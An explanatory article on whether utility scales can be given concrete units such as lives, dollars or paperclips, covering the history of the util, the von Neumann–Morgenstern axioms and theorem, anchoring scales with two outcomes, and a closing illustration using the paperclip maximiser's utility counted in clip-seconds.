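# Can a utility scale be defined by concrete outcomes such as lives, dollars or paperclips?

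## What is a utility number, and why would it need a concrete unit?

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, a utility is a number that expresses how strongly an agent favours an outcome. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or a machine. Economists, philosophers and statisticians use utilities to compare options with uncertain results, such as a surgical operation, an insurance policy or a lottery ticket. A unit of utility is called a util, or sometimes a utilon.

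Suppose a hospital manager values opening a new ward at 10 utils. A colleague may well ask what a util is, since, unlike a metre, it isn't something anyone can mark out on the floor. One natural solution is to choose a unit that people can point to and count, such as a life saved, a dollar or a paperclip. Whether this works depends on what sort of number a utility is.

### The basic terms

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about, such as a ticket winning its holder a holiday in Greece and the price of the ticket back. A preference is the agent's ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee. An agent who ranks neither above the other is indifferent. A lottery here means any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as "tea if this coin lands heads, milk if it lands tails."

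The expected value of a lottery over amounts of something is the average of those amounts, each weighted by its probability. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens gave an example in 1657, which the historian of economics Ivan Moscati retells in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. One player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. Huygens reasoned that the game is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings to the second player.

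In Huygens's game, shillings put a number on each outcome. A utility function does this for outcomes of any kind, with the numbers chosen so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Moscati imagines a draw with 10,000 tickets at five euros each, and a buyer for whom the Greek holiday has utility 60,000 and the loss of five euros has utility −7. The expected utility of buying a ticket is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If not buying has utility 0, this person does better to keep the five euros. The arithmetic is the same as Huygens's, but the result is no longer in shillings or any other unit.

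"Utility" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Many moral philosophers use it to mean welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, illustrates the difference with a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children. She prefers the outcome in which she suffers and they flourish, so it has the higher utility for her in the decision theorist's sense, even if it leaves her worse off. Duty, spite, love and appetite all count towards utility in that sense if they motivate the agent.

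### Three kinds of scale

The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale. The runner in second place finished behind the winner, whether by a hundredth of a second or by ten minutes, and it makes no sense to call third place three times first place. Any other numbers in the same order would give the same information.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that its zero and its unit are both conventional. Its makers chose the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50. The ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. The step from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit these steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

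Length is measured on a ratio scale, which means that people can choose the unit but not the zero point. An object with no length measures zero in every unit. A pencil's length can be given as 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches, but an arm four times as long as the pencil is four times as long whichever unit is used.

The answer to the colleague's question therefore depends on the scale. For a length, naming the unit is enough. For a temperature, we have to name two fixed points, because "10 degrees" means little until we know where the counting starts. For a runner in tenth place, the question has no answer, because the runner doesn't have ten of anything.

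Decision theory needs more than an ordinal scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk. If the numbers represent only this ranking, 3, 2 and 1 describe the agent correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8. If the agent is then offered a choice between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and milk, the two sets of numbers give different results. On the first set, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee, so the agent should be indifferent. On the second set, the toss has an expected utility of 46 and coffee has 0, so the agent should strongly prefer the toss, even though the agent's ranking is the same.

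An interval scale removes the difficulty. If we double the numbers 3, 2 and 1 and add 50, they become 56, 54 and 52. The toss now has an expected utility of 54, which again equals that of coffee. Moving the zero or changing the size of the unit never alters which lottery has the higher expected utility, so an agent can choose between lotteries without a natural zero and without knowing how big a util is. Decision-making therefore doesn't explain the demand for a concrete unit, much of which comes from history.

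### From units of pleasure to choices among lotteries

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who founded modern utilitarianism, wanted legislators to judge a law by adding up the pleasures it would produce and subtracting the pains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he held that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Legislators also had to consider the further pleasures and pains likely to follow, and the number of people affected. Bentham offered this calculation as an ideal that real deliberation could only approach.

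Bentham seems to have been undecided about whether pleasure comes in countable parts. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), a study of his views on measurement, quotes a marginal note in which he says that pleasures make up happiness as pence make up a pound. It also quotes his notes on punishment, where he says that money divides into parts that can be counted, but pleasure and pain do not.

The economist William Stanley Jevons tried to turn Bentham's list into mathematics. In an 1866 paper, he drew a feeling as a curve, with duration on the horizontal axis and intensity on the vertical, and took the area under the curve as the quantity of feeling. A unit of feeling would then be a certain intensity lasting a certain number of minutes. But in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he admitted that a unit of pleasure or pain was "difficult even to conceive".

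Jevons tried to solve this problem by measuring feelings by their effects. Physicists learn about gravity from the swing of a pendulum, and for the economist, he wrote, "the will is our pendulum", with market prices recording its movements. He added that units exist only to help people compare quantities, and that a mind weighing two pleasures compares them directly. His theory rarely needed more than such comparisons, because it was about points of balance, such as the moment when a shopper has bought enough tea that a little more would please them exactly as much as keeping the money it would cost. He still hoped that exact measurement would one day be possible.

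In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), the American economist Irving Fisher proposed a concrete unit of utility for a given person at a given time. The unit, which he named the util, is the utility of the last portion of a chosen amount of some commodity. His example was the hundredth loaf of bread that someone eats over a certain period. If the 85th loaf is worth twice as much to the eater as the hundredth, it has a utility of 2 utils, and if some quantity of oil is worth three times as much as the hundredth loaf, it has a utility of 3. A utility of 10 therefore means ten times the utility that the hundredth loaf adds.

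Fisher also separated utility from pleasure. He wrote that utility originates in the facts of human preference, and that economists need not take sides on whether pleasure and pain alone govern conduct. He came to think the word "utility", inherited from Bentham, was misleading. His 1918 paper *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?* proposed replacing it with "wantability", measured in "wantabs", though the term "util" outlasted "wantab".

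To use the unit he had defined with bread, Fisher had to establish that one loaf is worth twice as much as another, which he did by comparing bread with a second good. Suppose the hundredth loaf is worth as much to someone as a certain quantity of oil, and the 150th loaf is worth as much as half that quantity. Fisher concluded that the 150th loaf has half the utility of the hundredth. As Moscati explains in *More Light on Measuring Utility*, following an objection that the economist Ludwig von Mises raised in 1912, this conclusion holds only if half the oil has half the utility. Fisher assumed this without evidence, though the assumption probably does the least harm for small increments like the ones he was working with.

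Decisions do not need a unit of utility, but Moscati (2013), in *Were Jevons, Menger, and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, traces these writers' search for one to an older idea of measurement. Measuring an object meant finding the numerical ratio between it and another object taken as the unit, as one finds how many times a ruler fits along a table. Jevons and his contemporaries Carl Menger and Léon Walras, the founders of the economics of marginal utility, thought of measuring utility in the same way. Standard histories had described them as early believers in "cardinal" utility, which in modern economics means utility measured on an interval scale, but they did not have in mind a scale with an arbitrary zero.

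The historian Jean-Sébastien Lenfant objected that Fisher came closer to the modern idea than this account suggests. In reply, Moscati searched the major texts for the word "zero". Jevons's book uses it twice for a zero level of utility, Walras's main treatise once, and Fisher's thesis never. Moscati offers the count only as a rough indicator, but it fits with Lukas Beck and Anna Alexandrova's review of his book *Measuring Utility*. The review says that the early theorists never found a procedure for measuring their unit, and that many of them came to doubt that anyone could measure utility, though they still treated it as central to economics.

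Early in the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of demand and market equilibrium gives the same results without any unit of utility. The theory needs only each consumer's ranking of bundles of goods. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for dropping numerical utility from economics altogether. Their aim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences, was to purge the subject of "psychological hedonism". Economists who kept only the rankings became known as ordinalists.

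The ordinalists needed only a ranking to explain how shoppers choose among goods with known prices. But as the coffee drinker's coin toss shows, a ranking of sure things does not determine how to rank gambles. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people weigh gambles by expected utility, but Moscati reports that few economists still supported the idea by the early 1940s.

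Numbers came back into utility theory through choices under uncertainty. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that these choices reveal more than the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. If the same drinker finds coffee for certain exactly as good as a lottery with one chance in five of tea and four in five of milk, then coffee lies one fifth of the way up from milk to tea. Finding that fraction doesn't require anyone to introspect on quantities of pleasure or count anything except chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways, comparisons like this fix the whole utility function except for its zero and its unit.

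The new theory restored an interval scale, and economists spent much of the 1950s arguing over what its numbers measure. The scale is like Celsius before anyone used the freezing and boiling points of water to set its zero and the size of a degree. The word "util" survived from older discussions of how much utility a hundredth loaf of bread adds, and so did the expectation that a util must be an amount of something. In the new theory, a util has no size until somebody chooses one.

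### Two proposals

People who want to define utility by concrete outcomes may have either of two things in mind.

Concrete outcomes fix the zero and the unit of a utility scale. Someone picks two anchor outcomes, assigns them utilities of 0 and 1, and derives every other utility from the agent's preferences. The 0 might be the world as it stands, and the 1 might be the same world with one particular stranger saved from drowning. An outcome worth 10 utils is then ten times as far above the zero as that rescue, according to the agent's preferences. With these anchors, saving ten strangers might be worth 7, 10 or 12 utils, depending only on those preferences.

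(b) Utility is the amount of some good. An outcome's utility is the number of lives saved, dollars gained or paperclips made in it. Saving ten strangers has a utility of 10 because ten lives are saved, whatever the agent prefers. Since a count of lives or paperclips has a natural zero, utility would also be a ratio scale, and "twice as good" would mean twice as many.

The sentence "a util is a life saved" can express either proposal, which is no doubt why people confuse them. Fisher's loaf fits the first, at least as far as the unit goes, but his reasoning about oil relies on the second. The proposals differ in what they imply about a choice between saving five people for certain and tossing a coin to save ten or none. If utility is the number of lives saved, both options have an expected utility of 5, and the agent must be indifferent. If one life saved only sets the unit, the agent may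 prefer either option, and we can't assign utilities to saving five lives and ten until the agent has chosen.

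## What do choices among lotteries fix, and can two concrete outcomes supply the rest?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of a utility scale. Concrete outcomes can set both, and the proof shows why they can set nothing else.

### The axioms

Let A, B and C be outcomes or lotteries. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery with probability p of A and probability 1 − p of B. The plus sign only lists the prizes, and the agent gets just one of them.

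The usual textbook version has five conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
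5. Reduction: if two lotteries give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one takes a single draw and the other takes two.

Completeness is a strong demand when outcomes differ greatly in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that an agent should always be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern shared the doubt in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They thought whether people can always compare outcomes was a question of fact, and noted that without completeness, utility would be a list of several numbers instead of one.

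The standard defence of Transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a diner prefers steak to beer, ice cream to steak, and beer to ice cream. If the diner starts with a beer, they will pay a few cents to swap it for steak, a few more to swap the steak for ice cream, and a few more to get the beer back.

Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though they feel that no chance of death is worth taking for $10. An agent who really did refuse every such chance would have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and we could not give death a number on a scale with $10 as its unit.

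Independence is the most disputed of the five. The argument for it is that a lottery pays out only one of its prizes, so C can't spoil or improve A in the way that milk might spoil lemon tea. The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version has a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the option with the $2,500 prize in the second.

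No utility function fits both answers. After we cancel what tickets 35 to 100 contribute, the first answer requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Decision theorists disagree about whether people who give both answers are making a mistake. Either way, those people have no utility scale that could be given a concrete unit, at least while we describe the outcomes purely in dollars.

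The words "if and only if" in the fourth axiom are necessary. Some presentations, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, state Independence in one direction only: if A ≽ B, then the lottery with A in it is at least as good as the lottery with B. Suppose a person finds any chance of tea, however small, exactly as good as tea for certain, and finds only the certainty of milk worse. These preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other four axioms. But no assignment of utilities can represent them, because a coin toss between tea and milk would need a utility halfway between theirs, and this person finds the toss as good as tea.

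The reduction axiom doesn't hold for people who enjoy an extra round of gambling for its own sake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether their axioms ignored the pleasure of gambling, and said their version of the reduction axiom came closest to excluding it. They found the axiom plausible and kept it, and thought that dropping it would require a much more refined psychology than economists had.

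### The theorem

If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, then some function U assigns a number to each outcome such that, for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. If another function V also represents the agent's preferences in this way, then V = aU + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms.

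The mathematics is settled. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs for a finite set of outcomes in Lean 4, a computer language whose software checks every step of a proof. According to Qin and Shubik (2015), Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved the same result in 1953 from only three axioms, and the one that replaces Independence mentions only fifty-fifty lotteries.

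Von Neumann and Morgenstern implicitly assume a form of Independence, though none of their axioms has that name. They stated their axioms for "abstract utilities" instead of lotteries, so two equally desirable prizes count as the same object. Swapping one for the other inside a lottery therefore makes no difference.

### Building a utility function from gambles

The proof also gives a method for constructing a utility scale. Its basic step is the standard gamble, in which we find the probability that makes an agent indifferent between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery over a better outcome and a worse one.

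The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We choose Amsterdam and Cardiff as anchor outcomes, with U(Amsterdam) = 0 and U(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee that the two options are equally good at exactly one value of p. If that value is 3/4, the lottery has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so U(Bangkok) = 3/4. The utility of any outcome between the anchors is likewise the value of p at which the traveller finds that outcome and the lottery equally good.

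Now suppose the traveller likes Dakar even more than Cardiff. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* measures an outcome above both anchors by comparing the upper anchor with a lottery between that outcome and the lower anchor. We find the probability p at which Cardiff for certain is as good as a lottery that gives Dakar with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. Then 1 = p × U(Dakar) + (1 − p) × 0, so U(Dakar) = 1/p. If a coin toss between Dakar and Amsterdam is as good as Cardiff, Dakar has a utility of 2.

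Staying at home is worse than any of these trips, so we compare the lower anchor, Amsterdam, for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and staying at home. Let p be the probability of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the two. Since Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, 0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × U(home), so U(home) = −p/(1 − p). If p is 1/3, for example, staying at home has a utility of −1/2.

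*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how we can use expected utility to find the utilities without circularity. We run the rule backwards, from choices to numbers, as physicists do when they infer a quantity they can't see from its effects. We can test the result, because each number comes from one gamble but has consequences for all the others. For example, a coin toss between Dakar and staying at home has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−½) = 3/4, which is the utility of Bangkok. We didn't use the traveller's view of this toss to set the numbers, so we can now ask for it. If the traveller isn't indifferent between the toss and Bangkok, one of the axioms has failed and the numbers don't represent the traveller's preferences.

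For an agent who does satisfy the axioms, expected utilities always match preferences among lotteries. Take a lottery with a 40% chance of Bangkok, a 20% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. By Independence, we can replace Bangkok with a lottery that the traveller finds equally good, a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. By Reduction, we can then add up the chances of Cardiff, which come to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.5. The whole lottery is therefore as good as a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 0.5. We can reduce any lottery over these three trips to a lottery between the best and the worst, and the traveller prefers whichever gives the higher chance of the best. Li's proof uses the same steps for any finite number of outcomes.

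Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to object that they had tacitly assumed that one preference can be stronger than another. They replied that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities. If someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk would choose coffee over an even chance of tea or milk, that choice is the evidence that their preference for coffee over milk is stronger than their preference for tea over coffee. They called numerical utility "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

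### Why the zero and the unit stay free

We can now check that moving the zero or changing the unit makes no difference to any choice. Let V = aU + b, with a positive. Take a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Its expected value on the new scale is

p₁(aU(x₁) + b) + p₂(aU(x₂) + b) + … = a(p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …) + b(p₁ + p₂ + …).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a times the old expected utility of L, plus b. The same holds for every lottery, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant keeps the lotteries in the same order. If we multiply the traveller's utilities by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 4, Cardiff 5, Dakar 9 and staying at home −1. The coin toss between Dakar and home now has an expected utility of 4, so it still ties with Bangkok.

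No other change is safe. Suppose V is any function that fits the same agent as U. Choose two outcomes d and e, with e ≻ d, and let x be an outcome between them. There is one probability p at which the agent finds x exactly as good as pe + (1 − p)d. Both functions have to respect that indifference, so

U(x) = U(d) + p(U(e) − U(d)), and
V(x) = V(d) + p(V(e) − V(d)).

If we solve the first equation for p and put the result into the second, we get

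V(x) = V(d) + (U(x) − U(d)) × (V(e) − V(d)) / (U(e) − U(d)).

This has the form aU(x) + b, where a is the fraction at the end. The fraction is positive because both functions assign e a higher value than d. The same equation holds for outcomes above e or below d.

Squaring the utilities preserves the order of the three trips but gets some choices among lotteries wrong. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff move from 0, 0.75 and 1 to 0, 0.5625 and 1. The traveller prefers Bangkok to a 60% chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam), but on the squared scale the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.6 against 0.5625.

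The rule is easy to break by accident. Li illustrates uniqueness with a holidaymaker whose utilities are 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village, then rescales them by multiplying by 4 and adding 1. Paris becomes 5 and the village 1. Rome should become 3.8, but the paper has 3.5. With that value, the holidaymaker would give up Rome for any chance of Paris above 62.5%, with the village as the other outcome, instead of requiring more than 70%.

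What survives every permitted change is the ratio of one utility difference to another, such as

(U(x) − U(y)) / (U(z) − U(w)).

Subtracting one utility from another removes the constant b, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor a. A commenter on *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay by the blogger nyan_sandwich, pointed out that such a ratio involves three outcomes, whereas a ratio of lengths needs only two objects.

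Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with the history of temperature. At first people could only rank bodies as warmer or colder. Thermometers then fixed the scale except for its zero and unit, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. They did not try to find "an absolute zero and an absolute unit of utility", but they warned against declaring what a quantity can never be. If utility does have a natural zero, choices among lotteries can't reveal it, because those choices are the same wherever we put the zero.

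### Two anchors complete the scale

Choose one outcome, d, as the zero, and a better outcome, e, as one unit above it. Whatever utility function U we begin with, the anchored scale is

U′(x) = (U(x) − U(d)) / (U(e) − U(d)).

The formula gives 0 when x is d and 1 when x is e. Two people who start from different but equally correct utility functions for the same agent will get the same numbers, because the formula is a ratio of differences.

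Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on an online reference site, describes an agent whose utilities are 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. The table shows this agent's utilities on two anchored scales, along with two lotteries from the entry.

| | Original numbers | None = 0, vanilla = 1 | Vanilla = 0, chocolate = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ice cream | 0 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Vanilla | 5 | 1 | 0 |
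| Chocolate | 8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 50% none, 50% chocolate | 4 | 0.8 | −0.33 |
| 30% none, 70% chocolate | 5.6 | 1.12 | 0.2 |

In every column, the agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, and vanilla for certain to a 50% chance of chocolate. The step in utility from vanilla to chocolate is always 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla.

Those two preferences don't determine that chocolate's utility is exactly 8. Arbital remarks that an agent with 8.1 for chocolate would make the same choices. If none is 0 and vanilla is 5, any value between about 7.14 and 10 fits. Above 10, the agent would take the even chance of chocolate over vanilla, and below 7.14 it would take vanilla over the 70% chance. To get exactly 8, we need to know that the agent is indifferent between vanilla and a 62.5% chance of chocolate. Naming two anchors fixes what the numbers mean, but we still have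 to ask about gambles to find the numbers.

Any two outcomes d and e can anchor the scale if the agent prefers e to d, so the difference between them could be a rescued stranger, an extra dollar or an extra paperclip. If the agent doesn't care about paperclips, an extra one makes U(e) − U(d) zero, and the formula divides by zero. If d is the world as it stands and e is the same world with one more death, the denominator is negative and every ranking is reversed. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends dividing by the absolute value of the difference. The unit is then "as much as one death matters", and a death counts as −1.

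### A sandwich, a sunny day and a day as a whale

*Pinpointing Utility* opens by asking what it could mean for a day as a whale to be worth "10.3 awesomes", and answers by comparing that day with more ordinary things. Suppose that tomorrow will be rainy by default, with no treats. Suppose also that you are indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending the day as a whale, and between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain.

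If a normal day has utility 0 and a day with a sandwich has utility 1, the first indifference gives 1 = U(whale)/500, so the whale day has utility 500. The second gives 1 = 0.3 × U(sun), so the sunny day has utility 10/3. Since 10/3 divided by 500 is 1/150, you should find sunshine for certain exactly as good as one chance in 150 of the whale day.

That conclusion no longer involves the sandwich. If we had used the sunny day as the unit, the whale day would have a utility of 150 and the sandwich 0.3, and we would have reached the same conclusion. The information came from the two gambles, and the unit only helped with the arithmetic. According to the essay, we use a utility function to work out how our choices in some gambles limit what we can consistently choose in others.

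On the sandwich scale, the whale day is "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day". The unit is the difference in utility between one particular day without a sandwich and the same day with one, so the score doesn't imply that eating 500 sandwiches would be as good as being a whale. A day with 500 sandwiches is a different outcome, whose utility we would have to find with another gamble and may well be below zero. Fisher avoided this problem by naming the hundredth loaf as his unit, rather than bread in general.

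The axioms don't determine even the utility of a second sandwich. A 1/250 chance of the whale day has a utility of 2, but a day with two sandwiches may not. The same is true of a day with a sandwich and a 30% chance of sun, since some people might hate eating bread in the sun. In many cases such gains do add up, but whether they do depends on the particular agent's preferences.

A reader of the essay objected that something with such erratic value can't be a unit. Another commenter replied that the distance from Hawaii to the equator would make a good unit of distance, even though neither is a unit itself. In the same way, the difference in utility between two fully specified days is a unit of utility, even though a sandwich isn't.

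### What it makes sense to say in utils

"Chocolate has 1.6 times the utility of vanilla" is true in two columns of the ice cream table. In the third, vanilla has a utility of 0, so chocolate's utility isn't a multiple of vanilla's. The sentence isn't a fact about the agent, because its truth depends on where we choose to put the zero. "Twice the utility" does make sense for gains. Arbital points out that if one gain is worth 10 and another is worth 5, both from the same starting point, the agent wants the first twice as much. This means the agent is indifferent between getting the smaller gain for certain and having an even chance of the larger one.

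"Negative utility" means only that an outcome is worse than the one we chose as zero. Going without ice cream has a utility of −1.67 in the third column, but the person is no more miserable than in the first. We don't experience an outcome's position on the scale. This answers an objection imagined in *Pinpointing Utility*, that using the whale day as the zero would make us experience enormous disutility every normal day. A choice among options with utilities of −12, −11 and −10 is the same as a choice among 0, 1 and 2.

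We need a unit, and hence a pair of anchors, to say that an agent has gained one util, but we don't need a fixed zero, because a gain is a difference. We do need a zero to say that an outcome is worth one util. It makes no sense to ask how many utils an agent collected over a lifetime, because, as Arbital observes, we could just as well double the answer.

For the same reason, utils can't have diminishing returns. A second scoop of ice cream may be worth less to someone than the first, and if so it adds fewer utils. If a second util seemed worth less than the first, we would have given the agent the wrong numbers.

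Someone who claims that one gain is worth 1,000,000 utils and another is worth 1 should be willing to give up the smaller gain for a 1/999,999 chance of the larger one. Arbital makes this point, though it accidentally swaps the two gains, and adds that most people who give such a number don't mean it.

### Should we stop saying "utils"?

In 2013 a participant in an online discussion proposed replacing "utils" with "degrees utility". People add metres and double kilograms, and "utils" encourages them to do the same with utility. The word suggests that the unit is arbitrary, but not that the zero is arbitrary too. People who are used to Celsius know not to add yesterday's temperature to today's, and the participant hoped "degrees" would make them equally careful with utility.

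Some readers found "degrees utility" clumsy and saw no reason to depart from academic vocabulary. Others pointed out that, unlike "degrees Celsius", it doesn't name a particular scale with anchors that anyone can look up. The phrase might even lead people to compare 34 degrees for one player in a game with 54 degrees for another. The proposer agreed that this was a problem, but thought "utils" had the same problem and more. Perhaps a bare number would be the best warning, because it at least looks incomplete.

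One critic wanted to get rid of utils, the abstract unit of utility. The critic could find no consistent way to measure them that didn't turn into measuring something else, such as money, dopamine or quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years of life weighted by health. If we are really measuring one of those, the critic argued, we should name it. The right measure would depend on the problem, sometimes money and sometimes QALYs, with money limiting how many we can buy.

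The standard gamble answers the first part of this by measuring utility, at least roughly, as a ratio of preferences, without using dollars or QALYs. The critic also offered the diner with circular preferences among beer, steak and ice cream as proof that numerical utilities make no sense. That diner has no utility function, but no assignment of dollars or QALYs to the three would match the diner's choices either, because amounts of money or QALYs can't be ranked in a circle any more than utilities can.

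The critic is right that "50 utils" is useless without anchors, but we can state the anchors without replacing utility with a count of something. "Fifty times the gain in utility from a normal day to a day with a sandwich" is long but complete. Measuring in QALYs instead commits us to more, because it treats every gamble as equal in value to its average number of QALYs, whatever the agent would choose.

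### Anchors that are too far away

Any two anchors are as good as any others in theory, but in practice we have to ask people about gambles, and their answers are only approximate.

The whale day has a utility of 500 on the sandwich scale because the probability of indifference is 0.002. If the person's answer is off by a twentieth of a percentage point and the true probability is 0.0025, the utility should have been 400. If the true probability is 0.0015, it should have been about 667. An error of the same size for Bangkok, which lies between its anchors, would move its utility from 0.75 to 0.7505. For an outcome above both anchors, the utility is 1/p, so a small error in p produces an error in the utility roughly 1/p² times as large, which is 250,000 times when p is 0.002.

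Comparing two distant outcomes is even harder. Suppose a day as a dolphin has a utility of 480. To tell the dolphin from the whale on the sandwich scale, a person would have to distinguish a probability of 0.00200 from one of 0.00208. *Pinpointing Utility* compares this kind of measurement to measuring a physics experiment in microkelvins with a Fahrenheit kitchen thermometer.

The essay's remedy is to take the anchors from the decision itself, with the worst option as 0 and the best as 1. Every other option lies between them, and its utility is the probability of indifference, so an error in that probability causes an equal error in the utility. The essay's example is a choice in hell between a date with Satan, a month as a whale in a lake of fire, and the release of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The date is the least bad, so it gets 1, and the paperclips get 0. The essay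 puts the month in the lake at 0.999, which means accepting up to a one in a thousand chance of paperclips to have the date instead. This scale has no negative numbers, and the problem has the same form as choosing lunch from two decent sandwiches and a handful of dirt.

But the method works less well in this example than the essay suggests. The essay gives rough figures in QALYs: 5 trillion lost to the paperclips, 50 to the lake of fire and 1 to the date. If utility were linear in QALYs, the month in the lake would have a utility of about 0.99999999999. A utility of 0.999 would make that month as bad as losing 5 billion QALYs. The author concedes that the two sets of figures don't match, and suspects that 0.999 may only show how badly people grasp large numbers. When one option is vastly worse than the rest, the others all have utilities very close to 1, so comparing them again requires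 very fine probabilities. It is better to compare the date and the lake using a bad outcome closer to them in size, and to deal with the paperclips in a separate gamble.

The numbers also apply only within a single decision. The essay calls them "dimensionless", but a commenter objected that they still have a unit, which the author has stopped writing down. With these anchors, the unit is the gap between the date and the paperclips. If Satan adds an option worse than paperclips, every figure except the date's 1 has to change. A 0.999 in hell can't be compared with a 0.999 at lunch, where the unit is the gap between a good sandwich and the dirt. Comparing gains across decisions requires one pair of anchors for all of them. The essay allows for this by advising readers to calculate on the scale from 0 to 1 but record the results with an explicit zero and unit. The anchoring formula converts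 one into the other.

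## How fully must an outcome be described before it can carry a utility?

*VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the uses and abuses of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, cautions that the theorem concerns the value of outcomes, not items. A sandwich, a dollar and a paperclip are items, while a day with a sandwich is an outcome.

How much utility an item adds depends on what else is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better in hot weather than in cold. Suppose a hot weekend has a utility of 4 without lemonade and 9 with it, and a cold weekend has 2 without and 3 with. Lemonade then adds 5 utils on the hot weekend and 1 on the cold one, so it has no utility of its own. If the drinker might share it with a friend who loves lemonade, each case must be divided again by whether they share it.

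An outcome is described fully enough once the agent is indifferent between all the ways of filling in the rest. If a drinker doesn't care about the colour of the glass, for example, we can leave it out. The length of the description therefore depends on the agent. For most people it would be endless, since they care about their health, their friends, the news and a great deal else, but an agent that cared about only one thing ought to need a very short one.

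### A machine that counts paperclips

In discussions of artificial intelligence, the paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that cares only about paperclips. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines its utility as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip lasting one second adds one unit, or one "clip-second".

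Counting clip-seconds settles some questions that "a util is a paperclip" would leave open. A paperclip that lasts a year contributes about 31.5 million clip-seconds, so the machine prefers it to 30 million paperclips that last a second each. A clip-second a billion years from now counts as much as one today, so the machine will melt down a thousand paperclips to build a factory if it expects the factory to more than make up the loss. Because nothing else matters to the machine, the total number of clip-seconds is a complete description of a history of the universe for its purposes.

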